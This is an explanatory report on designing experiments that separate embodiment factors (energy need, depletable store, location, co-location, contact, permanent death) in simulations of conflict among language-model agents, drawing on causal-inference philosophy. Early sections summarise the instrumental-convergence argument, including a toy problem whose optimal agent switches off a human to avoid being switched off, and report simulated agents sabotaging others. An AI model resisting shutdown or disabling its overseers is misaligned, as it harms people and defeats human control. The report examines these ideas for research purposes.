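# Necessary and simulator-made links between embodiment factors in experiments on conflict among artificial agents

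## What are embodiment factors, and why vary them separately?

Embodiment factors are separable features of having a body, such as a need for energy or a position in space, that an experimenter can give an artificial agent or withhold from it. Researchers who study conflict put several agents in a simulated world, often with a large language model (a program that reads and writes text) choosing each agent's actions. They then count how often one agent harms, robs, blocks or removes another. If two worlds differ in only one feature and the counts differ too, that feature may have caused the difference.

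The experiments bear on a disagreement about where a motive for conflict comes from. The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI systems never passed through natural selection, and so lack both a survival instinct and the urge to dominate that grows out of one. Boudry (2026) largely agrees in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, but argues that selfishness could appear if people let AI systems evolve by blind natural selection. Both arguments start from evolution. The claim about bodies comes from the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who told Quanta Magazine in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that an AI that cared about its survival "would have to have a body". He meant a system whose parts depend on one another and on the outside world, with nothing guaranteed,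 rather than a humanoid shape.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that almost any goal gives an AI system reason to take resources and resist being switched off. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) defines "drives" as tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems will have unless a designer counteracts them. For example, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess would be more likely to win with more computing power and money, and could not win if someone unplugged it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) lists the means of getting what others own: trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, gave the argument a mathematical form in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his toy decision problem, the only reward comes from fetching coffee,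 a human may switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button. LeCun replied that competent designers would add safeguards to the objective, and Zador replied that attacking people invites retaliation and is therefore rarely the best plan. Russell's result holds for the problem he defined, and the replies concern how often real situations resemble it.

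These positions lead to different expectations about how the parts of a body affect conflict. On Di Paolo's account, the parts that put an agent's existence at risk should matter most, and a position on a map should matter little by itself. (He might well refuse to call a number in a simulation a body at all, in which case a simulation tests only a weaker, related claim.) On Omohundro's argument, an agent has a motive for conflict even without any of these parts. Bodies could still change the amount of conflict, because they change which resources are useful and who can get them; Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, named space, time, free energy and matter as the basic ones. Zador and LeCun have no reason to expect an energy meter alone to produce an urge to dominate. An experiment that switches on every part at once cannot distinguish between these views.

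### An all-or-nothing comparison

*The Dark Side of Embodiment* (Correia, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) shows the difficulty in a study of human teams with artificial teammates. Each participant played a collective risk dilemma with two artificial agents. In this game, players divide their effort between a common target and private profit, and everyone loses their profit if the group misses the target. One agent always invested in the team and the other always in itself. Seventy people played in the same room as two physical robots. Forty-one others played online with two agents that had no visible shape and communicated through silent speech bubbles.

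Participants identified more with the robot team than with the online team (3.87 against 2.93 on a scale from 1 to 7) but trusted both about equally. Those who had played with robots were also more likely to choose the selfish agent over the other one for future games (21.4%, against 2.4% of those who had played online). They cooperated almost as often as the online players, making an average of 2.40 cooperative choices out of four, compared with 2.44 online.

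It is hard to say which part of "embodiment" produced the differences that did appear. The robots had bodies and shared a room with the participant, but they also moved their gaze, changed posture and acted out emotions. A researcher explained the rules aloud in one condition, while participants read a tutorial in the other. Correia and colleagues cite a critique by Li, who surveyed 33 experiments and found that comparing a robot in the room with a virtual agent mixes physical presence with embodiment. To study presence, Li proposed comparing a robot in the room with the same robot on a video link, and to study embodiment, comparing a robot on a screen with a virtual character. One of the conference's reviewers called the confounds in the paper by Correia and colleagues "striking" and asked why nobody in the laboratory had met the disembodied agents. The team replied that age and gender were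 similar in the two groups and that earlier work had found online and laboratory samples comparable. This reply addresses who took part, but doesn't separate the effects of gaze, presence and having a body.

The experimenters measured human behaviour and judgement. They had fixed both agents' strategies in advance, so a body could not have made either agent more or less selfish. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether bodies make artificial agents fight one another.

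### Six factors

"Having a body" can be divided in many ways. This report divides it into six factors, each with two levels, absent and present. The definitions describe each factor when it is present.

| Factor | Definition |
|---|---|
| Energy need | The agent must obtain energy in order to go on acting. |
| Depletable store | The agent holds a stock of energy that its activity draws down and that can reach zero. |
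| Location | The agent has a position in a space, and the position limits what it can perceive or reach. |
| Possible co-location | The rules let two agents be at the same place, or within a stated distance, at the same time. |
| Possible contact | The rules let one agent touch another, for instance to push, hold or strike it. |
| Permanent death | An agent that ceases to function never functions again, and neither another agent nor a reset can bring it back. |

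Existing simulations contain different selections from this list, so a reader can infer little about a simulation from the word "embodied" alone. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) places five language-model agents in an economy that has no map. Each agent uses energy for every token (a word or piece of a word) it generates, gains energy by answering quiz questions, and shuts down when its energy reaches zero. A donation from another agent revives it. These agents have an energy need and a depletable store, but no location, no contact and no permanent death. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents move about a grid and are permanently removed when their energy reaches zero. *TerraLingua* (2026) also combines a grid world with energy and limited lifespans.

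Permanent death needs the most care to define because simulated agents can stop in several ways. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) distinguishes an episodic transition, after which the agent and environment start afresh, from a mortal one, after which no outside reset restores the agent. Only the mortal transition counts as permanent death here. Permanent death is "absent" both when an agent can never stop and when it stops but may restart, so an experimenter should say which case the comparison uses.

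Contact must stay distinct from conflict, which is the outcome. Agents need some way to harm one another even where they cannot touch. Otherwise contact raises conflict by definition, and we learn nothing from the experiment. Hansen and colleagues supply a suitable act in one version of their simulation, where an agent can sabotage a job without touching anyone by spending 10 energy to make it worthless to everyone who attempts it.

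### Cells, main effects and interactions

A cell is one combination of levels, one for each factor. With K two-level factors there are 2^K cells, and a full factorial design is an experiment that runs all of them. Two factors give four cells. The numbers in this table are invented, and stand for conflicts per 100 episodes:

| | Contact impossible | Contact possible |
|---|---|---|
| No energy need | 2 | 6 |
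| Energy need | 4 | 20 |

Adding an energy need raises conflict by 2 where contact is impossible (from 2 to 4) and by 14 where it is possible (from 6 to 20). The main effect of energy need is the average of these two changes, 8. Making contact possible raises conflict by 4 without an energy need and by 16 with one, so the main effect of contact is 10. The interaction, which measures how much the effect of one factor depends on the other, is 14 minus 2, or 12. *Causal Inference for Multiple Non-Randomized Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (Pashley and Bind, 2021) divides this difference by two, which would give 6, so comparing interactions across papers requires checking which convention each paper uses.

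For any number of factors K, their formula for a main effect adds the mean outcomes of all cells where the factor is present, subtracts those of all cells where it is absent, and divides by 2^(K−1). For energy need, that gives (4 + 20 − 2 − 6) / 2 = 8, as before.

An all-or-nothing comparison uses only two corners of the table, 2 and 20, and finds a difference of 18. That difference could arise in several ways. If contact alone caused the increase, the cell with only contact would read 20 and the cell with only energy need would read 2. If energy need alone caused it, those two values would be swapped. If the increase required both, each of the two cells would read 2. The corners are the same in all three cases, so repeating runs there can't show which one is true. With six factors, the comparison loses much more information, because a full design yields 63 separate effects (6 main effects,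 15 two-factor interactions and 42 higher-order interactions) and two corners still yield only one number.

Changing one factor at a time from a fixed starting point is better, but it still misses interactions. An experimenter who began in the cell with neither feature would see conflict rise by 2 with energy need alone and by 4 with contact alone. They would then predict a conflict level of 8 with both features, and would be wrong by 12.

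Interactions of this kind occur among language-model agents. Hansen and colleagues told agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's, and tested each instruction both with larger models using more energy per token (the baseline) and with all models using the same amount. Agents donated only when they had the group objective and larger models used more energy per token. In that condition, donations made up 29% of one smaller model's actions. Hansen and colleagues explain that agents donated to revive others, and that none shut down when all models used the same energy per token. The evidence is modest, with five runs per condition, and the equal-energy variant changed more than its name, "no size penalty", suggests. By the paper's formula, it also halved the energy per token for the smallest models. Still, someone who started with the selfish instruction and equal energy use,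 then changed only one of them, would have seen no donations.

### Opportunity and realised state

All six factors should be read as describing what the world makes possible, although only two have the word "possible" in their names. An experimenter decides whether agents can touch, whether a store can run empty and whether death is final. Whether an agent then touches another, runs out or dies depends on what the agents do. The experimenter controls the opportunities but not the realised states, so only the opportunities can serve as factors in a randomised design.

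Confusing the two leads to bad comparisons. When the agents in Hansen and colleagues' baseline were told to maximise their own energy, all five faced the same rule that zero energy means shutdown. The three smaller models stayed active for all 30 rounds of every run, while the two larger ones shut down in every run, one of them after about five active rounds on average. Comparing agents that shut down with agents that did not, to learn how shutdown affects behaviour, would therefore mean comparing large models with small ones. Contact carries the same risk, because quarrelsome agents may seek others out, so that touching and fighting occur together even if touching causes no fights.

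Agents may also rarely use an action that is available to them. When sabotage was available, only one agent chose it, four times across all the runs and only under the selfish instruction, and Hansen and colleagues saw no clear change in survival or energy. This result concerns the effect of permitting sabotage and provides little evidence about what frequent sabotage would do. The two effects are different estimands, the statistical term for the exact quantities an experiment is meant to estimate. Permitting something can have an effect even if it never happens. For example, agents that could die might hoard energy and rob their neighbours to avoid dying, so permanent death would raise conflict even if no agent died.

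### Cells that nobody can build

Six two-level factors make 64 cells, but an experiment cannot run them all because some cannot be built. For example, agents that have no location cannot share one, and more computing time will not change that. Pashley and Bind discuss a related problem in health data, where some combinations of exposures may be so rare that no one in the data had them. They point out that one such gap is enough to prevent the reconstruction of a full factorial design. The people missing from their data could have existed and would have had some outcome, whereas a cell that cannot be built has no rate of conflict to estimate.

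This also damages the main effects. The main effect of location is an average of 32 comparisons, each between a cell with location and the otherwise identical cell without it. In 16 of these comparisons co-location is possible, so the cell without location does not exist.

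## How can one tell a necessary link from one the simulator made?

The cell that combines possible co-location with no location is missing by definition, since agents must have locations to share one. This is a constitutive dependence, which no simulator could break without changing what the factors are. Other cells are missing from a simulator only because a programmer wrote a particular rule. If the code permanently deletes an agent whenever its energy reaches zero, for example, no agent in that world can run out of energy and later resume. This is a design-contingent dependence, because a short edit to the rule would remove it.

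An experimenter who mistakes a link made by the simulator for a necessary one leaves out a cell that an edited simulator could run. With the opposite mistake, the experimenter may write code for a cell that cannot exist and then report a conflict rate for whatever the code does instead.

### Independent fixability

The philosopher Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, proposes a test for whether variables are distinct enough for one to cause another. He uses an interventionist theory of causation, on which X causes Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y in a regular way. An intervention is a change to X that affects Y, if at all, only through X. Variables pass the test, which he calls independent fixability, if each can be set to any value it can take on its own while separate interventions set the others to any of theirs. A set of experimental factors therefore passes only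 if every cell of the full factorial design is possible.

Woodward's sense of "possible" excludes combinations that conflict with logical, mathematical or semantic relations among the variables, or with what he calls "certain structural or space-state relationships". He does not require a combination to be causally possible. In mechanics, for instance, one may specify a particle's position at noon and its position a minute later independently, even though the laws of motion exclude some pairs of positions.

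His example of failure comes from the philosopher David Lewis. One variable records whether a person says hello, and another records whether the person says it loudly. Nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello, so one of the four combinations of values is impossible, and the loud greeting cannot be a cause of the greeting.

A person can want to drink beer and not do so, or drink it out of politeness without wanting it. All four cells are therefore possible and the pair passes, even though here too one cannot describe the desire without mentioning drinking. Philosophers once argued on such grounds that desires could not cause the matching actions. A definition that mentions another factor is a reason to look more closely, but only checking the four cells can show whether the link is necessary.

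An experiment can sometimes settle whether a link is necessary without any judgement about concepts. Woodward concludes that the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane and the conductance of its ion channels can be fixed independently, even though the channels are part of the membrane. Hodgkin and Huxley, who modelled the nerve impulse, used a voltage clamp to hold the voltage at a chosen level whatever the channels did. Researchers can also alter the channels by molecular means while the clamp holds the voltage. By the same reasoning, if a simulator runs a combination of factor settings that was thought impossible, that combination is possible, provided that the factors still mean what they did before.

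### What should an experimenter hold fixed?

It is also unclear whether variables that fail the test can be causes at all. Under Woodward's original definition, X directly causes Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y while all the other variables under study stay fixed. The intervention must also be independent of any cause of Y that does not work through X. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, applies this definition to a decision, the brain state underlying it and the action that follows. On the view he examines, the decision supervenes on the brain state, which means that the decision cannot differ unless the brain state does (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supervenience and Determination*).

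According to the objection, the brain state causes the action along a purely physical path, so an intervention on the decision must leave the brain state alone. No intervention can do this, because changing the decision necessarily changes the brain state too. The objection concludes that the decision cannot cause the action. Leaving the brain state off the list of variables does not avoid the problem, because the definition of an intervention covers every cause of the action, listed or not.

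An "embodiment" switch is in the same position. Nobody can change whether an agent has a body while leaving energy need, location and the other four factors as they were. Read literally, the original definition would imply that having a body cannot cause conflict, however large a difference an experiment found. (Single factors are safer. An experimenter can still switch co-location on and off among agents that all have a location, and the definition asks only that the other variables stay at some fixed value.)

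In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) replied that arguments like this make mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. According to Baumgartner, the reply amends both definitions so that an intervention on X may change variables related to X by supervenience or definition, and a test of X need not hold those variables fixed. Woodward's main analogy is total cholesterol, the sum of one type that promotes heart disease and another that prevents it. It would be a mistake to try to vary the total while holding both types fixed. He also appeals to the practice of medical researchers, who do not try to hold a drug's chemical properties constant while varying whether patients take it.

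Baumgartner accepts the point about cholesterol, because the total is just the sum of its parts and so has no separate effect to confuse with theirs. He doubts that it extends to decisions, at least for philosophers who hold that mental properties are not reducible to physical ones. The decision and the brain state might both affect what happens next, or only the brain state might. Distinguishing these possibilities would require changing the decision while holding the brain state fixed, which is impossible. Since the amended definitions count the decision as a cause whenever interventions on it are accompanied by changes in the action, Baumgartner concludes that they do so on non-empirical grounds. The dispute is still open, and Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, develop what they consider the strongest version of the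 objection and then propose a way around it.

Most of this matters little if "embodiment" is just a name for some mix of the six factors. Embodiment then resembles total cholesterol, where Woodward and Baumgartner agree that one should not hold the parts fixed, and switching it on or off has no effect beyond that of its parts. Someone who believes that a body is more than any list of factors would face the disputed case, and switching the factors on and off could not confirm or refute that belief.

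### Causal models with constraints

In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) represent necessary and causal links in the same model. A standard causal model lists variables, the values each can take, and equations by which some variables determine others. It also lets one set all the variables at once to any values, even contradictory ones. For example, one could set LDL (low-density lipoprotein) cholesterol to 120 milligrams per decilitre, HDL (high-density lipoprotein) cholesterol to 70 and total cholesterol to 180, although LDL and HDL add up to 190. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a set of allowed states to the model, which in this example contains only the states in which the total equals LDL plus HDL.

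Any two of these settings are compatible. An LDL of 120 and a total of 180 leave 60 for HDL, and an HDL of 70 with the same total leaves 110 for LDL. The contradiction appears only when someone fixes all three. An experimenter who checks factors two at a time can therefore miss an impossible combination, so the test has to cover all the factors together.

A constraint can also be an inequality, as with location and co-location. Let L be 1 if agents have a location and 0 otherwise, and let K be 1 if co-location is possible and 0 otherwise. The constraint K ≤ L excludes one cell, K = 1 with L = 0, and allows the other three. If the constraint were K = L, it would exclude two cells, and L and K would be the same factor.

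Beckers and colleagues use temperature to show that a constraint affects how one can intervene. One researcher records it in Celsius (TC) and another in Fahrenheit (TF), so the constraint is TF = 1.8 × TC + 32. An outside condition U determines the Celsius value (TC = U), and a patient suffers heatstroke if TC is at least 40. If U is 35, TF is 95 and the patient is well.

Setting TC to 40 replaces the equation TC = U. The constraint then gives a TF of 104, and the patient has heatstroke. Setting TF to 104 leaves TC = U in force, which keeps TC at 35. The constraint then requires TF to be 95, so the model has no solution, and any claim about what would happen, including that the patient stays well, is only vacuously true. Setting TF to 104 therefore requires first disconnecting TC, which means deleting its equation. The constraint then moves TC to 40, and the patient has heatstroke.

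A simulator may give no warning of this kind. For example, it might compute each agent's energy from what the agent has eaten and done, then show that energy as a percentage in the agent's prompt. An experimenter who tries to raise a nearly empty agent's energy by overwriting the percentage with 90%, without changing the computation, changes only what the prompt shows. The program keeps running, and its rules still treat the agent as nearly empty.

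Whether a change looks impossible may also depend on what else stays fixed. Beckers and colleagues consider a point on a plane, which has two coordinates and a distance from the origin. Suppose the coordinates are 3 and 4, so the distance is 5. Sliding the point sideways can bring the first coordinate to 6, and so can pushing it outwards along the line from the origin. Rotating the point around the origin cannot, because the distance stays at 5. Similarly, twenty agents on a grid of sixteen squares must share squares. A world without co-location seems impossible here only because the design fixes the size of the grid.

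### One switch, many mixes

An instruction such as "raise total cholesterol" does not specify which parts of the total should change, and choosing which variables to disconnect makes that choice explicit. In a fuller version of the model by Beckers and colleagues, the total has a third part, VLDL (very low-density lipoprotein cholesterol). LDL adds to the plaque in arteries, HDL helps to clear it, and VLDL raises levels of triglycerides, which are harmful. Suppose LDL is 110, HDL is 50 and VLDL is 20, for a total of 180, and one raises the total to 200. Disconnecting only LDL raises it to 130 and increases plaque, while disconnecting only HDL raises it to 70 and decreases plaque. If one disconnects all three, they can take any levels that add up to 200, so the model does not determine whether plaque will increase or decrease.

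Spirtes and Scheines introduced the term "ambiguous" for such a manipulation. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, uses an imagined trial to explain the problem. Diets keep total cholesterol high in one group of patients and medium in another, and the medium group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease. This difference does not show the effect of total cholesterol, because a medium total may consist of low HDL and high LDL, or of medium amounts of each, and these combinations can affect the heart very differently. Dong points out that the ambiguity would remain even if the trial had no confounding and no random error.

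An experiment that only switches "embodiment" on and off has the same flaw. The numbers in this table are invented. In the first embodied world, agents short of energy rob one another. In the second, agents can move apart, and they avoid fights that might kill them permanently.

| World | Factors present | Conflicts per 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No body | None | 10 |
| Embodied, first version | Energy need, depletable store | 18 |
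| Embodied, second version | Location, permanent death | 3 |

Both embodied worlds have two of the six factors, so a score that counted factors would be the same for each. Yet embodiment raises conflict by 8 in the first version and lowers it by 7 in the second. If a reviewer pooled equal numbers of runs from the two, the average effect would be a rise of 0.5, which doesn't describe either version. Published simulations include different selections of the six factors, so this problem could arise in a real review.

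A coarse switch does no harm if the details make no difference to the outcome. Woodward requires all, or almost all, of the ways of producing a given value to have the same effect on the outcome. Gas temperature meets this requirement because it affects pressure in nearly the same way however the individual molecules move. Dong adds that an intervention may be well defined for one outcome and ambiguous for another. For example, if every embodiment factor added the same amount of text to a prompt, the number of factors would have a clear effect on prompt length but an ambiguous effect on conflict. Naming the added factors resolves the ambiguity. "Embodiment raised conflict" could mean many things, but "adding an energy need and a depletable store raised conflict by 8" is a clear claim about the first version.

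### Meaning, physical law and code

Ties between factors also differ in what keeps them in place, and therefore in who can break them.

| What keeps the tie in place | Example | Can a simulator break it? | Can a robotics laboratory break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Agents can share a location only if they have locations | No | No |
| Physical law | An agent that has a location needs energy to go on acting | Yes | No |
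| Code or prompt | An agent whose energy reaches zero never functions again | Yes | Yes, by recharging the battery |

Links that hold by physical law are harder to classify. A robot with a position in a room must obtain energy to keep acting. But the idea of a robot that needs no energy involves no contradiction, and a programmer can easily write a grid world where agents move without using any. By Woodward's standard, then, location and energy need are independently fixable. Inside a simulator, the link between them is design-contingent, since it exists only if a programmer copies it from physics.

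The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes a parallel case. The Moon's gravity causes the tides, yet perhaps no physical process could change the Moon's pull without also affecting the tides in some other way. For instance, a massive object used to shift the Moon might affect the tides directly. Woodward has argued that the causal claim still makes sense, because Newton's theory reliably predicts what would happen if only the pull changed. By contrast, no theory could predict the result of an intervention that contradicts itself. The comparison also suggests a limit on what simulators can show. Nobody has a theory as reliable as Newton's about how robots would treat one another if they needed no energy. A simulator can run that condition, but the result describes simulated agents, and applying it to robots takes further argument.

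*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) compares relations between variables by which interventions they hold under. In its model of an enzyme reaction, the amounts of free and bound enzyme add up to a constant total unless an experimenter fixes one of them from outside. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, holds under every intervention in the paper's framework. A programmer's rule is more like the enzyme total, because it stops holding once someone overrides one of its variables. This comparison helps to identify links that come from code, but it cannot distinguish definitions from physical laws. The constraint on total cholesterol and the ideal gas law both hold under every intervention, although only the first is true by definition. Telling them apart requires asking whether an exception would be a contradiction or only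 a violation of physics.

### A test in four steps

These ideas suggest a procedure for any pair of factors that always occur together, or for a larger set that never occurs in some combination:

1. Define each factor without mentioning the others.
2. Describe what an observer would see in the missing cell.
3. Look for an edit to the code or the prompt that would produce it.
4. Check whether each factor, after the edit, still fits its definition.

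The rule that an agent disappears for good when its energy reaches zero links a depletable store to permanent death, although neither factor's definition mentions the other. It excludes the case where an agent runs out of energy, stops and later resumes. Hansen and colleagues' rule that a donation revives an agent would produce that case. The store would still drain and could still reach zero, so the link comes from the simulator's code.

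The fourth step matters because a different edit could appear to remove only permanent death while also removing the energy need. If the programmer lets agents carry on as normal at zero energy, permanent death is absent and the store still fits its definition, but agents no longer have to obtain energy to keep acting. An experimenter who did not notice would attribute the combined effect of both changes to one of them. A tie can also leave the opposite cell missing. If agents can die only by running out of energy, a world with permanent death and no store needs its own edit, such as letting attacks kill.

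Co-location cannot be defined without mentioning location, but the beer example shows that this alone does not prove that the link is necessary. The second step gives stronger evidence, because one cannot coherently describe two agents that are in the same place but have no place. A programmer could still get past the third step by giving agents without coordinates a flag named "same_place" and letting any two flagged agents interact. The program would run and produce a conflict rate, but the flag would only permit interaction, and nothing in that world would have a location.

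A shared chat channel can reasonably be called a place where agents are together without a map, but this use of "place" has to apply to both factors. If being in a channel limits what an agent can perceive or reach, then the agent also has a location, and the supposedly missing cell is the familiar one with both factors present. Researchers can agree on all the code and numbers and still disagree about which cell they have run. Publishing the definitions with the code at least shows that they disagree about a concept.

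Independent fixability still requires such judgements. Woodward acknowledges that his condition relies on an idea of possibility that it does not explain. He also includes structural relationships, which leaves further room for argument. If a particular grid's rules count as part of the structure, a rule allowing only one agent per square would make co-location strictly impossible, and a programmer's choice would be mistaken for a necessity. When sorting links, it is safer to ask what any simulator could do and to treat the grid's rules as open to change.

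A deeper disagreement is over whether one can change a factor and still have the same agent. Dong describes the statistician Paul Holland's proposal that only treatments, such as drugs or diets, can be causes. The proposal excludes attributes such as race because they are part of what the subject is, and changing them would change other characteristics too. Many researchers think this is too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme example, a variable whose values are lizard, kitten and raven. One can write an equation that switches between these values, but it is doubtful that anyone has a coherent idea of turning a raven into a kitten.

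Most embodiment factors look like treatments, since an experimenter can run the same language model with or without, for example, an energy meter. Permanent death is harder to classify on Di Paolo's view that an AI could care about its survival only if its continued existence were not guaranteed. An agent with nothing at stake might then be a different kind of thing from one that can die. If so, removing the risk of death would replace the agent, and comparing the two conditions would no longer isolate the effect of the risk.

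## Does energy need imply depletability, and contact co-location?

Hansen and colleagues' agents need energy and hold a store of it that can run out. It is partly right that the need could not exist without the store, just as two agents could not share a location without each having a location. It is also partly right that contact implies co-location, since bodies that touch must be close together. How far each argument holds depends on what "depletable", "contact" and "the same place" mean.

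### Can an agent need energy that never runs out?

The argument for a necessary link starts from what a need is. *Knowledge of Need* (McLeod, 2011) suggests that when we ascribe to an organism an absolute need for something, we take the organism to be incapable of surviving unimpaired without it. An absolute need, such as a plant's need for sunlight, does not depend on anyone's goals. Such a need seems to require that the organism could be without the thing. Nobody would say that an agent needs seven to be a prime number, because seven could not fail to be prime. So an agent needs energy only if it could lack energy, and its supply must be able to run short.

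A robot on guaranteed mains power tests whether an agent that needs energy must also be able to run out of it. The robot has no battery, and a cable always delivers as much electricity as the robot uses. In a simulator, the guarantee can be complete. One line of code gives the agent its energy at every step, whatever anyone does, and another would stop any agent that received none. Because the supply never fails, the second line never stops the agent.

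This robot needs energy even though it never has to do anything to get it, just as people ordinarily need things they already have. McLeod distinguishes a dispositional need, which one must meet every so often, from an occurrent need, which one must meet now to avoid harm. We need sleep in the dispositional sense even just after a good night's rest. An occurrent need exists whether or not something is already meeting it, so the robot has an occurrent need for electricity at every moment, which the cable meets.

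*To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) supports the same answer. It holds that a person needs something if the quality, or expected quality, of their life depends on it counterfactually in a certain way, that is, if their life would go differently without it. For a robot, the ability to keep acting can replace quality of life. A guarantee of power makes a power cut less likely, or rules it out, but does not change what would happen to the robot if the power were cut. *Lacking, needing, and wanting* (2023) defines wanting as lacking something one needs, and "lacking" would be redundant in that definition if every need already involved a lack.

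So the robot needs energy and never runs short. Whether this breaks the link depends on how one reads "depletable".

| Reading of "depletable" | Meaning | Does energy need imply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | The agent could in principle be without energy, and would then stop | Yes |
| Possibility under the rules | Some course of events in the simulation leaves the agent without energy | No |
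| Actual shortage | The agent runs out of energy during the experiment | No |

If depletability is read as a disposition, energy need implies it, but only because this reading nearly repeats the definition of energy need. An experimenter could not remove the disposition and keep the need, so the two cannot be separate factors.

A need does not have to involve an actual shortage. Suppose a robot starts with 10 units of energy in its battery and uses 1 unit per step, while a cable supplies 0.8 units per step. The battery will be empty after 50 steps. The robot therefore needs energy equally in episodes of 40 and 60 steps, although it runs short only in the longer one.

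The reading in the middle row matters most for design. The definition of a depletable store requires that the stock "can reach zero", and a battery on a perfectly reliable charger can reach zero only in the sense that any battery can. Since the six factors describe what the rules of a world make possible, it is better to count a store as depletable only if those rules allow something to empty it. On this reading, the mains robot has an energy need but no depletable store, and an experimenter can run it. Adding power cuts would still not give it a store, because its supply could fail but it would hold no stock for its activity to draw down.

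Comparing this agent with one whose supply may fail would also inform the dispute about conflict, because it would separate the effect of needing energy from the effect of possibly going without. Alone, the agent with a guaranteed supply could be seen as an unfair test of whether energy need causes conflict, since it has no reason to rob anyone for energy. Di Paolo's account emphasises that nothing guarantees an organism's existence, so one would expect from it that the possibility of going without matters much more than the need itself.

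### A store without a need

Depletability does not imply energy need either. If an "energy" counter falls with each move but affects nothing else, the agent carries on as before when it reaches zero. A sceptic could fairly reply that a number on which nothing depends is not energy, but the implication also fails when energy has a use. Suppose running uses energy and walking does not. An agent with none left can still walk, so it has a depletable store but does not have to obtain energy to go on acting.

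The runner might still have a need in a weaker sense. McLeod separates existence needs, where going without soon leads to death, from a wider class of welfare needs, where going without does some harm. McLeod's example of a welfare need that isn't an existence need is vitamin D, because a shortage can cause rickets but doesn't threaten survival. If being slow harms the runner, the runner has a welfare need for energy. The energy-need factor has a stricter definition, based on whether the agent could go on acting. A researcher who counted welfare needs would therefore place the runner in a different cell.

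Instructions can also give an agent a need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* discusses whether "A needs X" is always incomplete until one adds what X is for. Mary may need a hat, for instance, to avoid sunburn. An agent told to keep its energy counter above 50 needs energy for that purpose, and McLeod would call this a relative need because it depends on a goal. The agent might rob others to keep the counter up, even though it could still act at zero. An experimenter who attributed the robberies to energy need would be wrong under the factor's definition, because the agent was following an instruction about a number.

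McLeod compares needs with medical conditions, which have signs and symptoms. Thirst is usually a sign that someone needs to drink, but a medicine can cause thirst in someone who does not need to drink. Similarly, a falling counter is a sign of need only if the agent's ability to act depends on the counter.

Agents with both factors or neither are easy to build, so all four combinations are possible. Energy need and a depletable store therefore pass Woodward's test, provided "can reach zero" refers to the rules of the simulation.

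### Must agents be close together to touch?

The argument about contact is stronger. Two bodies touch only when there is no gap between their surfaces, so they must be in the same place or in adjoining ones. Closeness is part of every touch, so rules that allow two agents to touch also allow them to be close. A comparable argument fails for energy because an agent can need energy for its whole existence without ever running short.

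If "contact" means touch, an archer who shoots an agent ten squares away is in conflict with it without contact, because only the arrow touches the victim. The attack is therefore not a counterexample to the claim that contact implies co-location. In a looser sense, people "stay in contact" by letter, and agents on a chat channel can be in contact without having locations at all. Using "contact" for any interaction thus breaks the link with co-location, but it also replaces the factor with a different one. The last of the four steps would reveal this change, because it checks whether each factor still fits its definition.

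Long limbs are a harder case because they involve real touch. Suppose a robot with a fixed base uses an arm three squares long to push another robot three squares away. The robots are in the same or adjoining places if a robot's place is the whole region its body fills, including the arm, but not if its place is only the square under its base. Either convention is reasonable, but a program that stores one pair of coordinates for each agent uses the second, under which contact does not imply co-location.

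The same thing can happen without long limbs if each square holds only one agent and agents can push their neighbours, because they can touch but never share a square. The definition of co-location includes agents "within a stated distance", so whether neighbours count as co-located depends on the distance the experimenter states.

Whether possible contact implies possible co-location depends on three distances. Let *d* be the greatest distance at which two agents count as co-located, *r* the greatest distance at which one can touch the other, and *m* the smallest distance the rules allow between them. Co-location is possible when *m* ≤ *d*. If the agents have an action that involves touching, contact is possible when *m* ≤ *r*. So if *r* ≤ *d*, possible contact guarantees possible co-location for any value of *m*. If *r* > *d*, contact is possible without co-location when *d* < *m* ≤ *r*.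 The distances in this table are invented and measured in squares, with 0 for the same square and 1 for adjoining squares.

| World | *m* | *r* | *d* | Co-location possible? | Contact possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents may share a square and touch within it | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| One agent per square; only the same square counts as co-location | 1 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| One agent per square; adjoining squares also count | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
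| Long arms; agents must stay two squares apart | 2 | 3 | 1 | No | Yes |

The two worlds with one agent per square could run on identical code, because changing *d* from 0 to 1 changes no agent's behaviour. It only moves the world into a different cell of the experimental design. An experimenter who wants "co-located" to mean "close enough to touch" should set *d* equal to *r*, which makes contact without co-location impossible. One who wants to study agents that touch across a gap between squares should fix a smaller *d* in advance.

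The relation between contact and co-location can also depend on how large a "place" is. If a place is a whole room, agents at opposite walls are co-located although neither can reach the other without moving. If a place is the exact region that a solid body fills, two bodies never share one, even while they touch.

Laboratories that choose different distances can combine their results if they record how their variables relate, as Beckers and colleagues link Celsius to Fahrenheit. If one laboratory sets *d* at 0 and another at 1, every pair of agents that the first counts as co-located also counts as co-located for the second, but not the reverse. A review that treated the two variables as the same would mix different cells.

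Co-location does not imply contact. Two agents might share a square but be able only to move and speak, or they might pass through each other. If *d* is at least as large as *r*, the link therefore excludes only the cell where contact is possible but co-location is not.

### Other links that may seem necessary

| Candidate link | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Co-location requires location | Necessary | Agents cannot be at the same place unless each has a place. |
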